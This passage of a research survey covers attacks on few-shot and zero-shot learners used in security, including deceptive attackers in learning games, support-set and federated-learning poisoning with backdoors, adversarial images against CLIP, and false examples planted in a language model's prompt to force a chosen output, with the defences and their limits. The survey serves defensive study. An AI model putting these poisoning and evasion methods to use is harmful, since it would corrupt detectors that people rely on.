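The attacker can still tell small lies, particularly when two targets are almost equally attractive and it loses little by choosing the wrong one. The defender's algorithm has to tolerate these errors, which is easier with the shared solution that Haghtalab and colleagues found because the defender can approach it from any direction. The defender's total loss, compared with using the best coverage from the start, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, plus an amount that depends on the attacker's patience. A defender that doesn't know how patient the attacker is can run several copies of the algorithm with increasingly long delays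 and compare what they rule out, but the guarantee is then weaker.

Waiting 50 rounds is useless against an intruder who strikes three times. The limit on lying also depends on the largest prize. If the early strikes are worth at most a hundredth of the final one, an attacker could fake all of them and still give up less than 0.05 each time. This seems realistic for an intruder who makes low-stakes probes of a network for months before stealing a valuable database. A delay that discourages lying when strikes have similar value may not deter such an attacker.

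These results cover particular kinds of games, while *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) considers the general problem of choosing a learning method when the opponent will respond to it as well as possible. Researchers had found an efficient solution for a learner who knows the opponent's payoffs exactly, but understood fairly little about unknown payoffs.

### How far to trust a model of the opponent

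Poker programs face a similar problem. After watching an opponent for a few hands, a program could exploit the opponent's apparent habits, but these may be due to chance or meant to mislead. It could instead play a cautious strategy that nobody can exploit, but it would give up the extra winnings. In 2009 Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling proposed a compromise called a *data-biased response*, in which the program relies on its model of the opponent only as much as the observations justify.

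The program assumes that in each situation the opponent will follow the model with some probability and otherwise do whatever is best for itself. This probability rises with the number of times the program has observed the opponent in that situation, up to a chosen maximum. The probability is zero in situations never observed, so the program makes no assumption there and prepares for the strongest play. The program then calculates the best strategy against this partly predictable opponent. An earlier method used the same level of trust in every situation, so it relied on guesses where it had no data.

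The defender can set trust to n / (n + 4) after n observations, the same form as the earlier shrinkage formula. Suppose an attacker has struck the archive three times, and the defender's model predicts that it always will. Trust is 3/7, so the defender assumes a 3/7 chance of a strike on the archive and a 4/7 chance of a strike wherever it would do most damage. The best response is still to split the guard's time equally. After five strikes on the archive, trust reaches 5/9, and the best response is to keep the guard at the archive all the time.

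An attacker could then walk into the unguarded laboratory. The method keeps the defender from reading too much into three observations, but it does not account for whether the attacker staged them, and five staged strikes were enough to mislead the defender in this game. Capping trust in the model below one half would prevent this, but in such a simple game the defender would then never benefit from the model. More complicated games may offer better compromises, since the defender can set a different level of trust for each situation.

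### Defenders trained on simulated attackers

The calculations above involve a few choices. Real networks involve far more, so researchers often train defenders in simulation and then test them on attackers that weren't in the training. This is meta-learning with simulated opponents as the past tasks.

*Scenario-Agnostic Zero-Trust Defense with Explainable Threshold Policy* (Ge, Li and Zhu, 2023) simulates an account that an attacker keeps trying to take over. The defender can't see who controls the account and relies on alerts, which go off 90 per cent of the time when the attacker is in control and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. After each step, the defender uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability that a legitimate user controls the account. If this probability falls below a threshold, the defender resets the account, which causes legitimate users some inconvenience.

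Ge and colleagues train the threshold on 1,000 scenarios that differ in the attacker's stealth or the system's vulnerability. In a new scenario, the defender makes one small adjustment to the threshold. In all ten comparisons, the adjusted threshold had a lower average cost than a fixed threshold suited to the average scenario. The reduction ranged from 0.2 to 6.5 per cent and was often smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Adjusting a single number may not allow much more improvement.

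They also trained a cautious version for the worst mix of scenarios. The table gives average costs under the distribution of attackers from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attack groups and their techniques, and under the worst-case distribution.

| Defence | Cost with catalogue mix | Cost with worst-case mix |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 28.89 | 36.18 |
| Adjusted threshold | 27.89 | 33.75 |
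| Cautious threshold | 32.11 | 32.48 |

Compared with the adjusted threshold, the cautious threshold lowers the loss by 1.27 in the worst case but raises it by 4.22 with the catalogue's mix. It would be worth using only if the worst case were fairly likely.

The adjustment needs more data than "few-shot" suggests, because the defender decides which way to move the threshold by running simulations of the new scenario, each up to 100 steps long. It therefore needs either a simulator that already resembles the new attacker or enough live experience to replace one. The attackers succeed or fail with fixed probabilities and don't react to the threshold, so the experiment tests how the defender copes with scarce data but not with deception.

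Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, give their simulated attackers more freedom. They study *federated learning*, in which many devices train a shared model on their own private data and send only their updates to a server. A malicious device can send updates that make the model worse overall or plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes the model give an answer the attacker has chosen. The defender at the server can't inspect the private data and, in the more realistic version of the problem, doesn't know how many devices are hostile or what the attackers are trying to do.

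The server first trains in a simulation. It starts with a small sample of real data, uses a generative model to produce more, and practises against a range of attacks, including some from programs that learn by trial and error to do as much damage as possible. During the real training run, the server adjusts its defence using what it observes, over 50 rounds for images of handwritten digits and 100 for small colour photographs. In experiments, the defence performed strongly against mixed and unfamiliar attacks. Without either the simulated practice or the later adjustment, it failed against malicious attacks.

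In an earlier paper on the same approach, *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that ordinary meta-learning isn't enough, because an attacker who is also learning can find ways around the defence after it has adjusted. They therefore train the simulated attackers against the adjusted defence, so that the server prepares for the attackers' response. They also distinguish *uncertain* attacks, which the server practised against but may or may not face, from *unknown* ones, which were absent from its practice.

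Li and colleagues prove that the training converges, but slowly. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many training steps, with 16 times as many samples in each, or 64 times as many samples in all. The proof relies on a condition that they say lacks theoretical justification, although some experiments support it. A separate result covers attacks that the server hasn't trained against, provided they aren't too different from those it has.

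In the published training procedure, each simulated attacker learns to beat a defence that has already adjusted. The procedure does not reward an attacker for misleading the defence while it is still adjusting, which is what the attacker that faked a preference for the archive did. A real attacker present for all 50 or 100 rounds would have many chances to do this.

### Unfamiliar timing in a game of hidden moves

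Sometimes a defender has no time to adjust to a new attacker. *PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) tests a defender in this position, which can respond to what it finds during a game but can't train any further. The test uses a version of FlipIt, a game in which two players fight for control of something such as a server, and neither automatically sees when the other has moved. In each of 100 steps, a player can do nothing, check who is in control, or seize control. Checking subtracts 1 from the player's score, seizing control subtracts 2, and each step in control adds 1.

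Each of the five training attackers follows a simple rule, such as moving every four steps or striking in bursts. Defenders trained against a single attacker earned 40.0 on average against that attacker, but they typically do badly against others, and using one requires knowing the opponent. The best general defender trained against a changing mix of attackers and practiced more against the difficult ones. It earned 31.1, compared with 23.2 for a defender trained against the five attackers one after another and 13.8 for the best defender that follows a fixed rule.

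Cadet and colleagues then changed the attackers' timing. The table compares the defender trained on a mix of attackers with the one trained on attackers in sequence.

| New attacker | Trained on a mix | Trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Moves every 6 steps | 29.6 | −10.4 |
| Moves every 8 steps | 45.9 | 36.8 |
| Bursts of 6 moves, 8-step cycle setting | 4.2 | −19.0 |
| Bursts of 3 moves, 16-step cycle setting | 37.2 | 27.9 |
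| Checks every 8 steps, retakes control later | 49.4 | 43.0 |
| Checks every 6 steps, retakes control at once | 29.9 | −10.9 |
| Checks every 8 steps, retakes control at once | 30.1 | 32.1 |
| Average | 32.3 | 14.2 |

Training on a mix clearly helped, most of all against attackers who moved or checked every six steps, or whose bursts were twice as long as those in training. Even so, Cadet and colleagues found that the defender trained this way generally did best when the new interval was a multiple of the four steps common in training. It earned only 4.2 against the longer bursts.

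The defender averaged 32.3 against the new attackers, slightly more than the 31.1 it earned against its training opponents. This suggests that the new attackers, which followed the old rules with different settings, were not especially difficult. The result is encouraging for a defender who expects variations on familiar attacks, but it may not hold against an intruder with a new kind of plan. Although the defender trained on no examples of the new attackers, its success depended on 20,000 training games against similar ones.

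Training against more varied opponents did not always help. When Cadet and colleagues added earlier versions of the trained player to the pool of opponents, the player did worse against the original five attackers. The learned players ended in a stalemate, with each checking often and retaking control as soon as it lost it.

### Attackers who take turns

A new attack can do damage before a defender retrains to counter it, though continual retraining should still help against opponents who change. *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Rivas and Piplai, 2026) simulates several attackers that take turns against an intrusion detector, which retrains after each round. The attackers earn rewards for getting malicious traffic past the detector and for altering it differently from one another. The defender learns to choose among four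 retraining methods, some of which use labels from human analysts.

In the main experiment, four successive attackers reduced the detector's accuracy to 89.0, 34.8, 7.4 and 4.3 per cent. Retraining after each attack restored it to between 88 and 98.5 per cent. On a mixture of harmless, malicious and altered traffic, accuracy fell less but was still only 44.7 per cent after the fourth attack. Across their experiments, Rivas and Piplai report an average accuracy of 35 per cent after an attack, compared with about 68 per cent in earlier work. They conclude that the defender adapts mainly to alterations it has already seen and remains vulnerable to new ones.

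Another of their experiments makes it less clear that switching attackers causes the damage. A single attacker playing three rounds in a row reduced accuracy to 88.8, 31.5 and 4.8 per cent, almost the same as three different attackers did. The attacker may have kept finding new alterations, or repeated retraining may have made the detector easier to fool. To separate these explanations, the experimenters could keep an attacker's alterations fixed from round to round and test whether accuracy still falls.

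The attackers also change the 1,825 numbers that represent a network packet rather than the packet itself, so some of these changes may not correspond to any packet that would still carry out the attack. The damage was less consistent when the permitted changes were much smaller. One attacker left accuracy at 98.6 per cent, while another reduced it to 7.8 per cent.

### What simulated attackers cannot show

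In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) studied adaptive attacks on image classifiers in which the attacker sees only the classifier's final answer to each query. Researchers usually set up such attacks by hand to get around a known defence. In this study, the attack instead adjusted its settings and its methods of avoiding detection as it ran. It outperformed a leading adaptive attack and got past a leading defence that looks for suspiciously similar queries. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found that defences had to adapt too.

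Even this attacker could only adjust options its designers had given it. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues distinguish setting the available controls well from inventing new ones, and considered the latter impossible to automate at the time. In PoolFlip, for example, no attacker can steal a password or bribe a guard, however long it trains. A successful simulated attack can reveal a real weakness if the simulation is accurate enough, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the defender is secure, because a person might think of something the simulation doesn't allow.

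A defender can't learn from simulations how common deception is either. The experimenter sets the attacker's goals, its patience and how much it loses with each false move, and in the game with one guard those choices determined whether deception was worthwhile. A defender would have to estimate all three from real attackers, who have good reason to conceal them.

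## Experiments that attack few-shot and zero-shot learners

Laboratory experiments can ignore the attacker's motives. The experimenter alters some data within a fixed limit and measures how much a trained model's accuracy falls. The main experiments use photographs, where a limit such as "no pixel may change by more than 3 per cent" is easy to state and enforce.

An attacker can alter a query (evasion), which affects one case, or alter the support set (poisoning), which affects every case the learner classifies afterwards. For the security team with three intercepted samples, the intruder could disguise the fourth sample or could have staged one of the first three. A learner may withstand one attack and fail against the other, so the results need separate treatment.

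### One false example among five

A nearest-average classifier with K examples of a class gives each a weight of 1/K, so moving one example by some distance moves the average by 1/K of that distance. In the earlier case, the dividing line stood at 4.5, halfway between the two averages. To get a real attack at (5, 2) past the defender, the intruder has to push the line beyond 5, which means moving the average of the class it tampers with by more than 1. With 20 examples of that class in the support set, the intruder must move one of them by more than 20 units. With three examples, the distance falls to 3 units. With one, it falls to 1 unit, because the false example is then the whole class and the intruder sets the average directly.

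Replacing the average with the median helps if there are enough examples. Suppose three honest samples have first coordinates of 6, 7 and 8, and the intruder adds two false ones at 100. The average is 44.2, but the median is 8. The median of five values stays within the range of the honest ones if at most two are false, but if three of the five were at 100, the median would be 100 too. A median of three tolerates only one false value, and with a single example the median gives no protection. When every sample is honest, the median is less precise than the average. For five normally distributed values, its variance is about 43 per cent higher.

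Even two false samples in five can do some harm to a median by moving it, at each coordinate, from the middle honest value to the largest or smallest. If the honest samples are normally distributed, this shifts the median by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. In an embedding with 100 coordinates, a shift of that size in every coordinate could move the median a total distance of about 8.5 standard deviations.

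This arithmetic assumes the attacker can move the embedding at will. In practice the attacker changes the input, so the attack depends on how far a small change to the input moves the embedding. For photographs, a small change usually moves it very far.

### Training against altered queries

In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) attacked only the queries and left the support sets clean. Their attack, *projected gradient descent*, takes 20 steps. Each step changes the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, then trims the change so that no pixel's brightness differs from the original by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 3 per cent.

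They tested the attack on three meta-learning methods, including the prototypical network (the nearest-average method). With five examples per class on Mini-ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 100 classes, the methods got between 70 and 78 per cent of clean queries right and 0.00 per cent of altered ones. The result was the same on a second set of photographs, CIFAR-FS, and with one example per class.

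*Adversarial training*, in which the model trains on altered images instead of clean ones, hardly helps when it is applied only while the model adapts to the new task. It raised the accuracy of MAML, the meta-learning method that adapts from a learned starting point, from 0.03 to 1.55 per cent on altered Mini-ImageNet queries. A handful of images seems too few to make fragile features robust.

Goldblum and colleagues therefore moved the adversarial training into the earlier stage, when the model practises on past tasks. They call this *adversarial querying*, and it looks for starting parameters θ that solve

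min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(A(θ, S), x + δ, y) ].

The model adapts to a clean support set S, which produces the classifier A(θ, S). An attacker then adds to a query x, whose true label is y, the change δ of size at most ε that maximizes this classifier's error L. Training adjusts θ to reduce the average of this worst-case error over many past tasks and queries. The model is therefore trained under the conditions it will face in use, where it adapts to clean examples and then classifies an altered query. If finding each altered image takes n steps, training needs n + 1 times as many gradient steps as ordinary meta-learning.

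The table compares methods on Mini-ImageNet with five examples per class. R2-D2 is a meta-learner that keeps its embedding fixed and fits only a linear classifier to each new task. ADML is an earlier robust version of MAML. Its designers had tested it only against a weak attack. "Robust transfer" means ordinary adversarial training on all past classes at once, followed by adaptation to the new task.

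| Method | Clean queries | Altered queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary R2-D2 | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| ADML | 47.8% | 18.5% |
| Robust transfer with R2-D2 | 39.1% | 25.3% |
| Adversarial querying with R2-D2 | 57.9% | 31.5% |

Adversarial querying beats the other robust methods on both measures, though it loses 15 points of clean accuracy. But 31.5 per cent is a low score. If the tasks had the usual five classes, a program that always gave the same answer would score 20 per cent under any attack. With one example per class, adversarial querying scored between 17.7 and 20.6 per cent on altered Mini-ImageNet queries, depending on the meta-learner, which is little or no better than that program. It did better on CIFAR-FS, scoring 26 to 32 per cent with one example per class and 40 to 45 per cent with five. This gain from extra examples fits the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues that robustness needs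 more data than accuracy does.

Adapting only the last layer of MAML to the new task, instead of the whole network, raised accuracy on altered queries from 23.1 to 25.2 per cent and on clean ones from 33.5 to 40.1 per cent. Altering the support images as well as the queries during training brought no improvement, but this variant was tested with clean support sets, so the result doesn't show whether such training would help a defender whose examples are false.

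### Altering one support image in 25

Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, attacked the support set and left the queries clean. Each task had five classes with five support images each, and the attacker could alter up to ten of the 25. The attacker knew the model and how it adapts. It chose the images one at a time, trying each remaining image and keeping the one that did the most damage. The attacker could not see the test images, so it maximised the adapted model's error on the clean support images and relied on the damage carrying over to the test images.

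The table gives MAML's accuracy on Mini-ImageNet under attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. The number of adaptation steps affected accuracy.

| Support images altered | After 1 adaptation step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| 1 of 25 | 48.2% | 56.6% |
| 2 of 25 | 42.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 of 25 | 25.6% | 40.6% |
| 10 of 25 | 16.2% | 22.8% |

Altering one image in 25 lowered the score by 10 to 15 points. Random noise of the same size in ten images lowered it by only about one point, so the harm comes from the direction of the change, not from worse picture quality. With ten altered images, MAML did worse than a model that started from random settings with no experience of past tasks. That model scored 23.4 per cent after one step and 27.5 per cent after ten.

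These figures cover only tasks on which the clean model was more than 55 per cent accurate, because Xu and colleagues saw no point in attacking tasks where the model had already failed. The attack was weaker on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, even though each pixel could change by up to 30 per cent. One altered image lowered one-step accuracy from 99.0 to 96.2 per cent, and ten altered images lowered it to 61.4 per cent. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' finding that nearly black-and-white images are easier to protect.

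In another test, the attacker wanted the model to fail on a single class. When the attacker altered all five examples of that class, the model recognised only about 10 per cent of the class's test images. With MAML, the attacker could also harm recognition of one class by altering examples of another, such as changing the dogs so that the model misses cats. This hardly worked on prototypical networks, because changing the dogs doesn't change the average of the cats. That is somewhat reassuring for a team worried about how well its model recognises ordinary traffic, but an intruder mostly wants the model to miss the intrusion, and the intruder supplies the examples of that class.

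### Poison that works on one model and not on another

Xu and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the victim. In *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) tested how much an attack depends on that knowledge. They designed a set of false images jointly, tracing each pixel's effect through the learner's whole adaptation to the results on many queries. They compared this with an attack that needs much less computation. It alters each image separately to fool a finished classifier, as an evasion attack would, and then adds those images to the support set.

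Their learner, Simple CNAPs, works with support sets of up to 500 images. The attacker altered a fifth of the examples in every class, changing each pixel by up to 5 per cent. When the attacker knew the model, the joint attack sharply reduced accuracy, even on queries the attacker had not used in designing it. Accuracy on photographs from ImageNet fell from 52.2 to 14.8 per cent, whereas the attack that needs less computation reduced it to 42.8. On aircraft, accuracy fell from 78.5 to 7.2 per cent under the joint attack and to 65.3 under the other. Accuracy again fell least on handwritten digits, where the joint attack reduced it from 90.3 to 68.9 per cent.

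Then they tried the same false images on a model trained on the same data in a similar way, but with a different feature extractor, the part of the network that produces the embedding. The attacker could now alter half the support set and change each pixel by up to 30 per cent. Accuracy fell from 54.5 to 3.6 per cent on the original model but only from 40.1 to 28.9 on the new one. The attack that needs less computation did about equally well on the new model. These pixel changes are several times larger than those in the other experiments on photographs above, though Oldewage and colleagues call them mostly imperceptible. When the attacker altered only a fifth of the support set and varied the clean images in the hope of finding a more general attack, the new model's accuracy fell by 3.4 points.

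So hiding the embedding model gives a defender some protection against a staged support set, perhaps more than secrecy usually provides in security, but there are two gaps. First, if a team downloads a public model and adapts it with three samples, the intruder can download the same model. Second, the joint attack became stronger when the attacker relabelled the support images to match the target model's predictions before designing the attack. Accuracy on the new model then fell from 43.9 to 19.2 per cent. An intruder can collect such predictions whenever the defender's reaction, such as blocking a connection, reveals how it has classified something.

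### Checking whether the examples agree

A defender might instead look for false examples before learning from them, for instance by checking whether the examples of a class resemble one another. A careful attacker can pass that check. Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, replaced all five support images of one class with altered versions, then used four of the five to classify the fifth. On Mini-ImageNet, one of their learners put the fifth image in the same class as the other four 78 per cent of the time when the images were clean, and every time when they were altered.

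Tan and colleagues turned this into a detector. They pass four of the images through a filter that keeps the main content and removes fine detail, then compare the learner's scores for the fifth image before and after filtering. The score barely changes for clean images, but it changes a lot if the agreement depended on small, carefully placed changes, because filtering destroys that agreement.

They report results as the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen false support set looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Their best filter is a neural network trained to preserve the learner's embedding, and it needs no examples of attacks. It scored at least 0.997 against the gradient attack with a limit of 12 levels in 255, with three learners on two sets of photographs. It scored between 0.942 and 0.999 against a second type of attack.

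These scores are excellent, but they don't show whether the detector would be usable when false support sets are rare. With an AUROC of 0.999, a detector set to catch 90 per cent of false sets could still flag up to 1 per cent of clean ones. If it did, and one support set in 1,000 were false, only about one flag in 12 would be correct.

The detector was also less accurate when only one of the five images was false, because one time in five that image is the one held out and the filter never touches it. Tan and colleagues suggest averaging over several splits, and note that a single false image also does less damage. The method needs at least two examples, so it can't help a one-shot learner. The attacks in these tests aimed to fool the learner, not the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for changes that survive it, or stage behaviour that differs in substance and has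 no fine detail to remove, like the decoy at (14, 1).

### Classes described in words

A zero-shot learner that works from descriptions has no support set to poison for a new class. The attacker can only alter the query, unless it can tamper with the description or the original training data.

The most studied example is CLIP, which learned from over 400 million captioned images from the web. One network turns an image into an embedding, another does the same for text, and training brings the embeddings of matching pairs closer together. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's embedding with those of phrases such as "This is a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. A user can add a class by writing a phrase, although the training captions may well have mentioned that class many times.

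CLIP is highly vulnerable to altered images. Experimenters often limit the change to one brightness level in 255, an eighth of what Goldblum and colleagues allowed, and still mislead it. According to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), TeCoA, from 2023, was the first method to improve the zero-shot robustness of such models. TeCoA alters images from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and trains CLIP's image network to match the altered images with the right class names. The resulting robustness carries over to other collections of images without further training.

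CLIP loses some of its general ability when it is tuned with TeCoA or its successors, and its robustness transfers less well to unfamiliar kinds of images. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes both problems to how these methods train. CLIP learned from varied captions, but they retrain it on a fixed list of classes, with many different dogs all matched to the same phrase. Later methods tried to limit the loss by penalising the tuned model for departing from the original CLIP's outputs, directing its attention to the parts of the image that the text describes, or writing richer descriptions.

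Xing and colleagues instead continue CLIP's original training on altered images. They collected one million captioned images from the web, about as many as ImageNet has. In each batch, the attacker alters all the images together to make the model mismatch images and captions, and the model learns to match them correctly. Across 14 sets of test images, this did better than earlier adversarial tuning. They also added two penalties. One keeps the model's matching scores close to those for clean images and to the original CLIP's, and mainly improved robustness. The other does the same for the embeddings and mainly preserved accuracy on clean images.

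*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports another recent improvement, also tested on ImageNet and 14 other collections. Against a 20-step gradient attack limited to changes of one level in 255, its average robustness was 6.4 per cent higher than that of FARE, an earlier tuned version of CLIP. It was also more robust than earlier methods when the attacker could make larger changes. The attack computes each step from the tuned model itself, with full knowledge of its weights, which makes it a more demanding test than replaying images that fooled the original CLIP. However, it is only one standard attack, and an attacker who adapts it to the defence may do better.

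Retraining the whole image network takes a lot of computation. *Adversarial prompt tuning* leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains only a short additional input that helps the model match altered images with their correct labels. Other methods need no training and add a defence while the model is in use. Xing and colleagues still consider retraining the most effective approach.

These gains are real, but they apply only to changes too small for a person to notice, because an altered photograph of a dog must still look like a dog. An intruder may not need to keep its changes small, so a description of its past habits may no longer be true, and a robust embedding won't correct that.

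### False examples in a prompt

In-context learning brings the support set back. The examples now sit in a language model's prompt, where anyone who can write to the prompt can alter them. The simplest models that theorists study have one layer and no non-linear steps. With suitable weights, such a model predicts a number for a new case x from N examples by computing

(1/N) × the sum of yₙ (xₙ · x),

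where yₙ is the number attached to example n, and xₙ · x measures how similar that example is to the new case. One example has a weight of 1/N, as in the nearest-average method. With 40 examples, a false one with a similarity of 1 moves the prediction by 1 if the attacker changes its number by 40. Nothing limits how large a number the attacker can write, so one false example is enough to produce any answer.

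*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) found that larger transformers have the same weakness as the simpler linear ones. The experimenters trained models built like GPT-2, an early language model, to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. They then altered a few of the examples to force a chosen output for an unaltered query. Adversarial training made the models much more robust, whether done during the original training or afterwards.

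With eight-layer models, more examples in the prompt improved robustness against a fixed number of false ones, but not against a fixed proportion. We would expect this from the 1/N weights, because five false examples in 50 have the same total weight as 50 in 500. Adding more incident reports to a prompt therefore helps a defender if the intruder has planted only a few, but not if the intruder wrote a tenth of all reports.

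*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* takes the same approach to a learner that chooses repeatedly between options and sees a reward each time. During training, a population of attackers falsifies the rewards while the model learns to find the best option anyway. The trained model outperformed standard algorithms for this problem, including some designed to handle false rewards. This result, like the one for network defenders trained against simulated attackers, covers the kinds of attack that the attackers in training could produce.

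### Robustness learned before the task arrives

The remaining possibility is to leave the examples honest and ask whether a model can learn robustness once, in advance, and apply it to every later task. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, proved a result of this kind. It is adversarial querying carried over to prompts, since the model trains on clean examples and altered queries from many tasks. The theorem makes strong assumptions:

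- The model is a transformer with a single layer and linear attention, which real language models don't use.
- Each training task has one strong feature, which always matches the label, and many weak ones that are only slightly related to it.
- A new task may have several strong features, many weak ones and some irrelevant ones. Their variation must be in proportion to their size, and few of the useful features may tend to move against the others.
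- The examples in the prompt are honest, and the attacker can change each feature of the query by at most a fixed amount.

Suppose a new task has 10 strong features that average 1 and 1,000 weak ones that average 0.05, all pointing towards the correct label. The attacker can shift each by 0.1. A model with ordinary pretraining gives every feature the same weight, so the correct answer scores 10 + 50 = 60. The attacker can subtract 0.1 from each of the 1,010 features, or 101 in total, which reverses the answer. The adversarially pretrained model weights each feature by its average size in the prompt's examples. The correct answer then scores 10 × 1² + 1,000 × 0.05² = 12.5, and the attacker can subtract only 0.1 × (10 + 50) = 6, so the model still answers correctly.

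The weak features here are a twentieth of the size of the strong ones. Ignoring constants, Kumano and colleagues show that the ordinary model becomes vulnerable when there are more than about 20 weak features for each strong one, while the adversarially pretrained model fails only above about 400, the square of 20. If the attacker in training is too strong, the best the model can do is output zero for every case.

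The theorem concerns the average margin by which the right answer wins, and a model with a good average can still often be wrong. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) bounds the error rate itself, for models with more layers. The adversarially trained model's error under attack approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve, even one that knew the new task completely. The remaining gap shrinks with the square root of the number of training tasks and in proportion to the number of examples in the prompt. Ordinary pretraining leaves a gap that no amount of data closes, except in the simplest tasks.

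A small example shows where that gap comes from. Suppose one feature averages 1 with a variance of 1, and another averages 0.1 with a variance of 0.01. For clean data, the best weight for each is its average divided by its variance, which gives 1 and 10. These weights rely heavily on the second feature because it is small but varies little, and they classify 92 per cent of clean cases correctly. An attacker who can move a case by a total distance of 0.51 will concentrate on that feature and reduce accuracy to about 1 per cent. The best defence against this attacker adds 1 to each variance before dividing, which gives weights of 0.5 and 0.1. Accuracy is then 85 per cent on clean cases and 69 per cent under attack. Ordinary pretraining provides no incentive to add anything to the variances, however many tasks it includes.

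Both papers also report tests on images, with two classes at a time. The first three rows show results for Kumano and colleagues' single-layer models, and the last two show results for Kumano's six-layer models. The six-layer models use standard attention and were tested on classes absent from training. The attack limits differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Images | Ordinary pretraining, clean / altered | Adversarial pretraining, clean / altered |
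|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 94% / 4% | 93% / 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91% / 20% | 89% / 62% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 68% / 21% | 64% / 34% |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs) | 77% / 28% | 67% / 53% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 78% / 24% | 75% / 62% |

Adversarial pretraining helps in every row. However, always giving the same answer would score 50 per cent on two equally common classes, and the robust model scores below that on CIFAR-10 and barely above it on Tiny ImageNet. The results for digits, clothing and Caltech-256 are more encouraging.

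It is less clear that any of this helps a defender with three samples. In Kumano's model, an ordinary predictor needs only one example to come within a fixed distance of its best possible error, while a robust one needs a number that grows with the square root of the number of features, the same growth rate that Schmidt and colleagues found. The main simulation put 100,000 examples in each prompt. All the tasks also share the same averages and variances and differ only by a rotation, so the results would cover a new intruder only if its data were a rotated version of an earlier intruder's. Both theorems assume that the examples in the prompt are trustworthy, so they offer no protection against an attacker who has written some of them.

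## Experiments that detect new attacks from a few examples

A few-shot learner can also be the detector. The new class is then a type of attack that has just appeared, and the support set holds the few cases the defender has caught. Most of the experiments below assume that those cases are genuine, so they can show whether a handful of examples is enough, but not what happens when an attacker has staged some of them.

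### Practising on nine known attacks

Attackers keep inventing ways to alter images so that classifiers misclassify them, and most detectors of altered images need tens of thousands of training examples. In *MetaAdvDet*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tried to build a detector that could learn to detect a new attack method from one or five examples. They applied 15 published methods to handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. They used nine methods for training, five for testing and the remaining one to choose the settings.

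Training is a form of meta-learning, with known attacks as the past tasks:

1. The program builds 20,000 small tasks. Each asks the detector to tell real images from images that one attack method has altered.
2. For each task, the program copies a master network and trains the copy for 12 steps on the support set, which has one or five images of each kind.
3. It tests the copy on 70 other images from the task and works out how the network should change to reduce the errors.
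4. After every 30 tasks, it adds up these corrections and applies them to the master network.

Each task simulates the arrival of a new attack. When a real one appears, the defender copies the master network and trains the copy for 20 steps on the few available examples.

The table gives *F1 scores*, which combine the share of real images that the detector accepts with the share of accepted images that are real. A perfect detector scores 1. If half the test images are real, a detector that accepts every image scores 0.667.

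| What is new in the test | Images | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack method | Photographs | 0.685 | 0.791 |
| Attack method | Clothing | 0.848 | 0.944 |
| Attack method | Digits | 0.987 | 0.993 |
| Images (trained on digits) | Clothing | 0.799 | 0.870 |
| Images (trained on clothing) | Digits | 0.956 | 0.981 |
| Attacker knows the detector | Photographs | 0.548 | 0.607 |
| Attacker knows the detector | Clothing | 0.882 | 0.967 |
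| Attacker knows the detector | Digits | 0.920 | 0.990 |

With one example of a new attack on photographs, the detector scores 0.685, barely better than accepting everything. Five examples raise the score to 0.791, which is still modest. If both kinds of error are equally common, the detector gets about 21 per cent of the images wrong. An ordinary network of the same design, trained on a balanced set of the same attacks and tuned on the same five examples, scored only 0.643, so training on many small tasks clearly helped.

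Ma and colleagues also tested the detector on images altered to fool a different classifier from the one used in training. With one example, it scored between 0.83 and 0.86 on photographs. The detector had already trained on every attack method in that test, so a new attack method seems harder for it than a new target classifier.

The last three rows are an easier test for the defender than they appear. The attacker fully knows the master network and looks for images that fool both it and the classifier. The defender then tunes a copy of the master network on one or five of those images, and the attacker never gets to attack the tuned copy. Even with this advantage, the detector does worse on photographs than a program that accepts everything.

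### An overall accuracy that hides the thefts

*Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Roszeitis, Jüttner and Buchmann, 2026) reviews 21 studies published since 2022, selected from 1,358 records found in three databases. Most of the studies used five or fewer samples per class, but their methods and test settings varied so widely that comparing their accuracies is a poor way to judge which detector is best.

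*A Method of Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Based on Meta-Learning Framework* (Xu, Shen and Du, 2020) reports the accuracy of up to 99.62 per cent that Li and colleagues cite. Its detector, FC-Net, learns by comparing pairs of traffic samples, one normal and one malicious. One part of the network extracts features from the samples and another compares them. Li and colleagues got very different results when they adapted FC-Net to DAPT 2020, a dataset of multi-stage intrusions.

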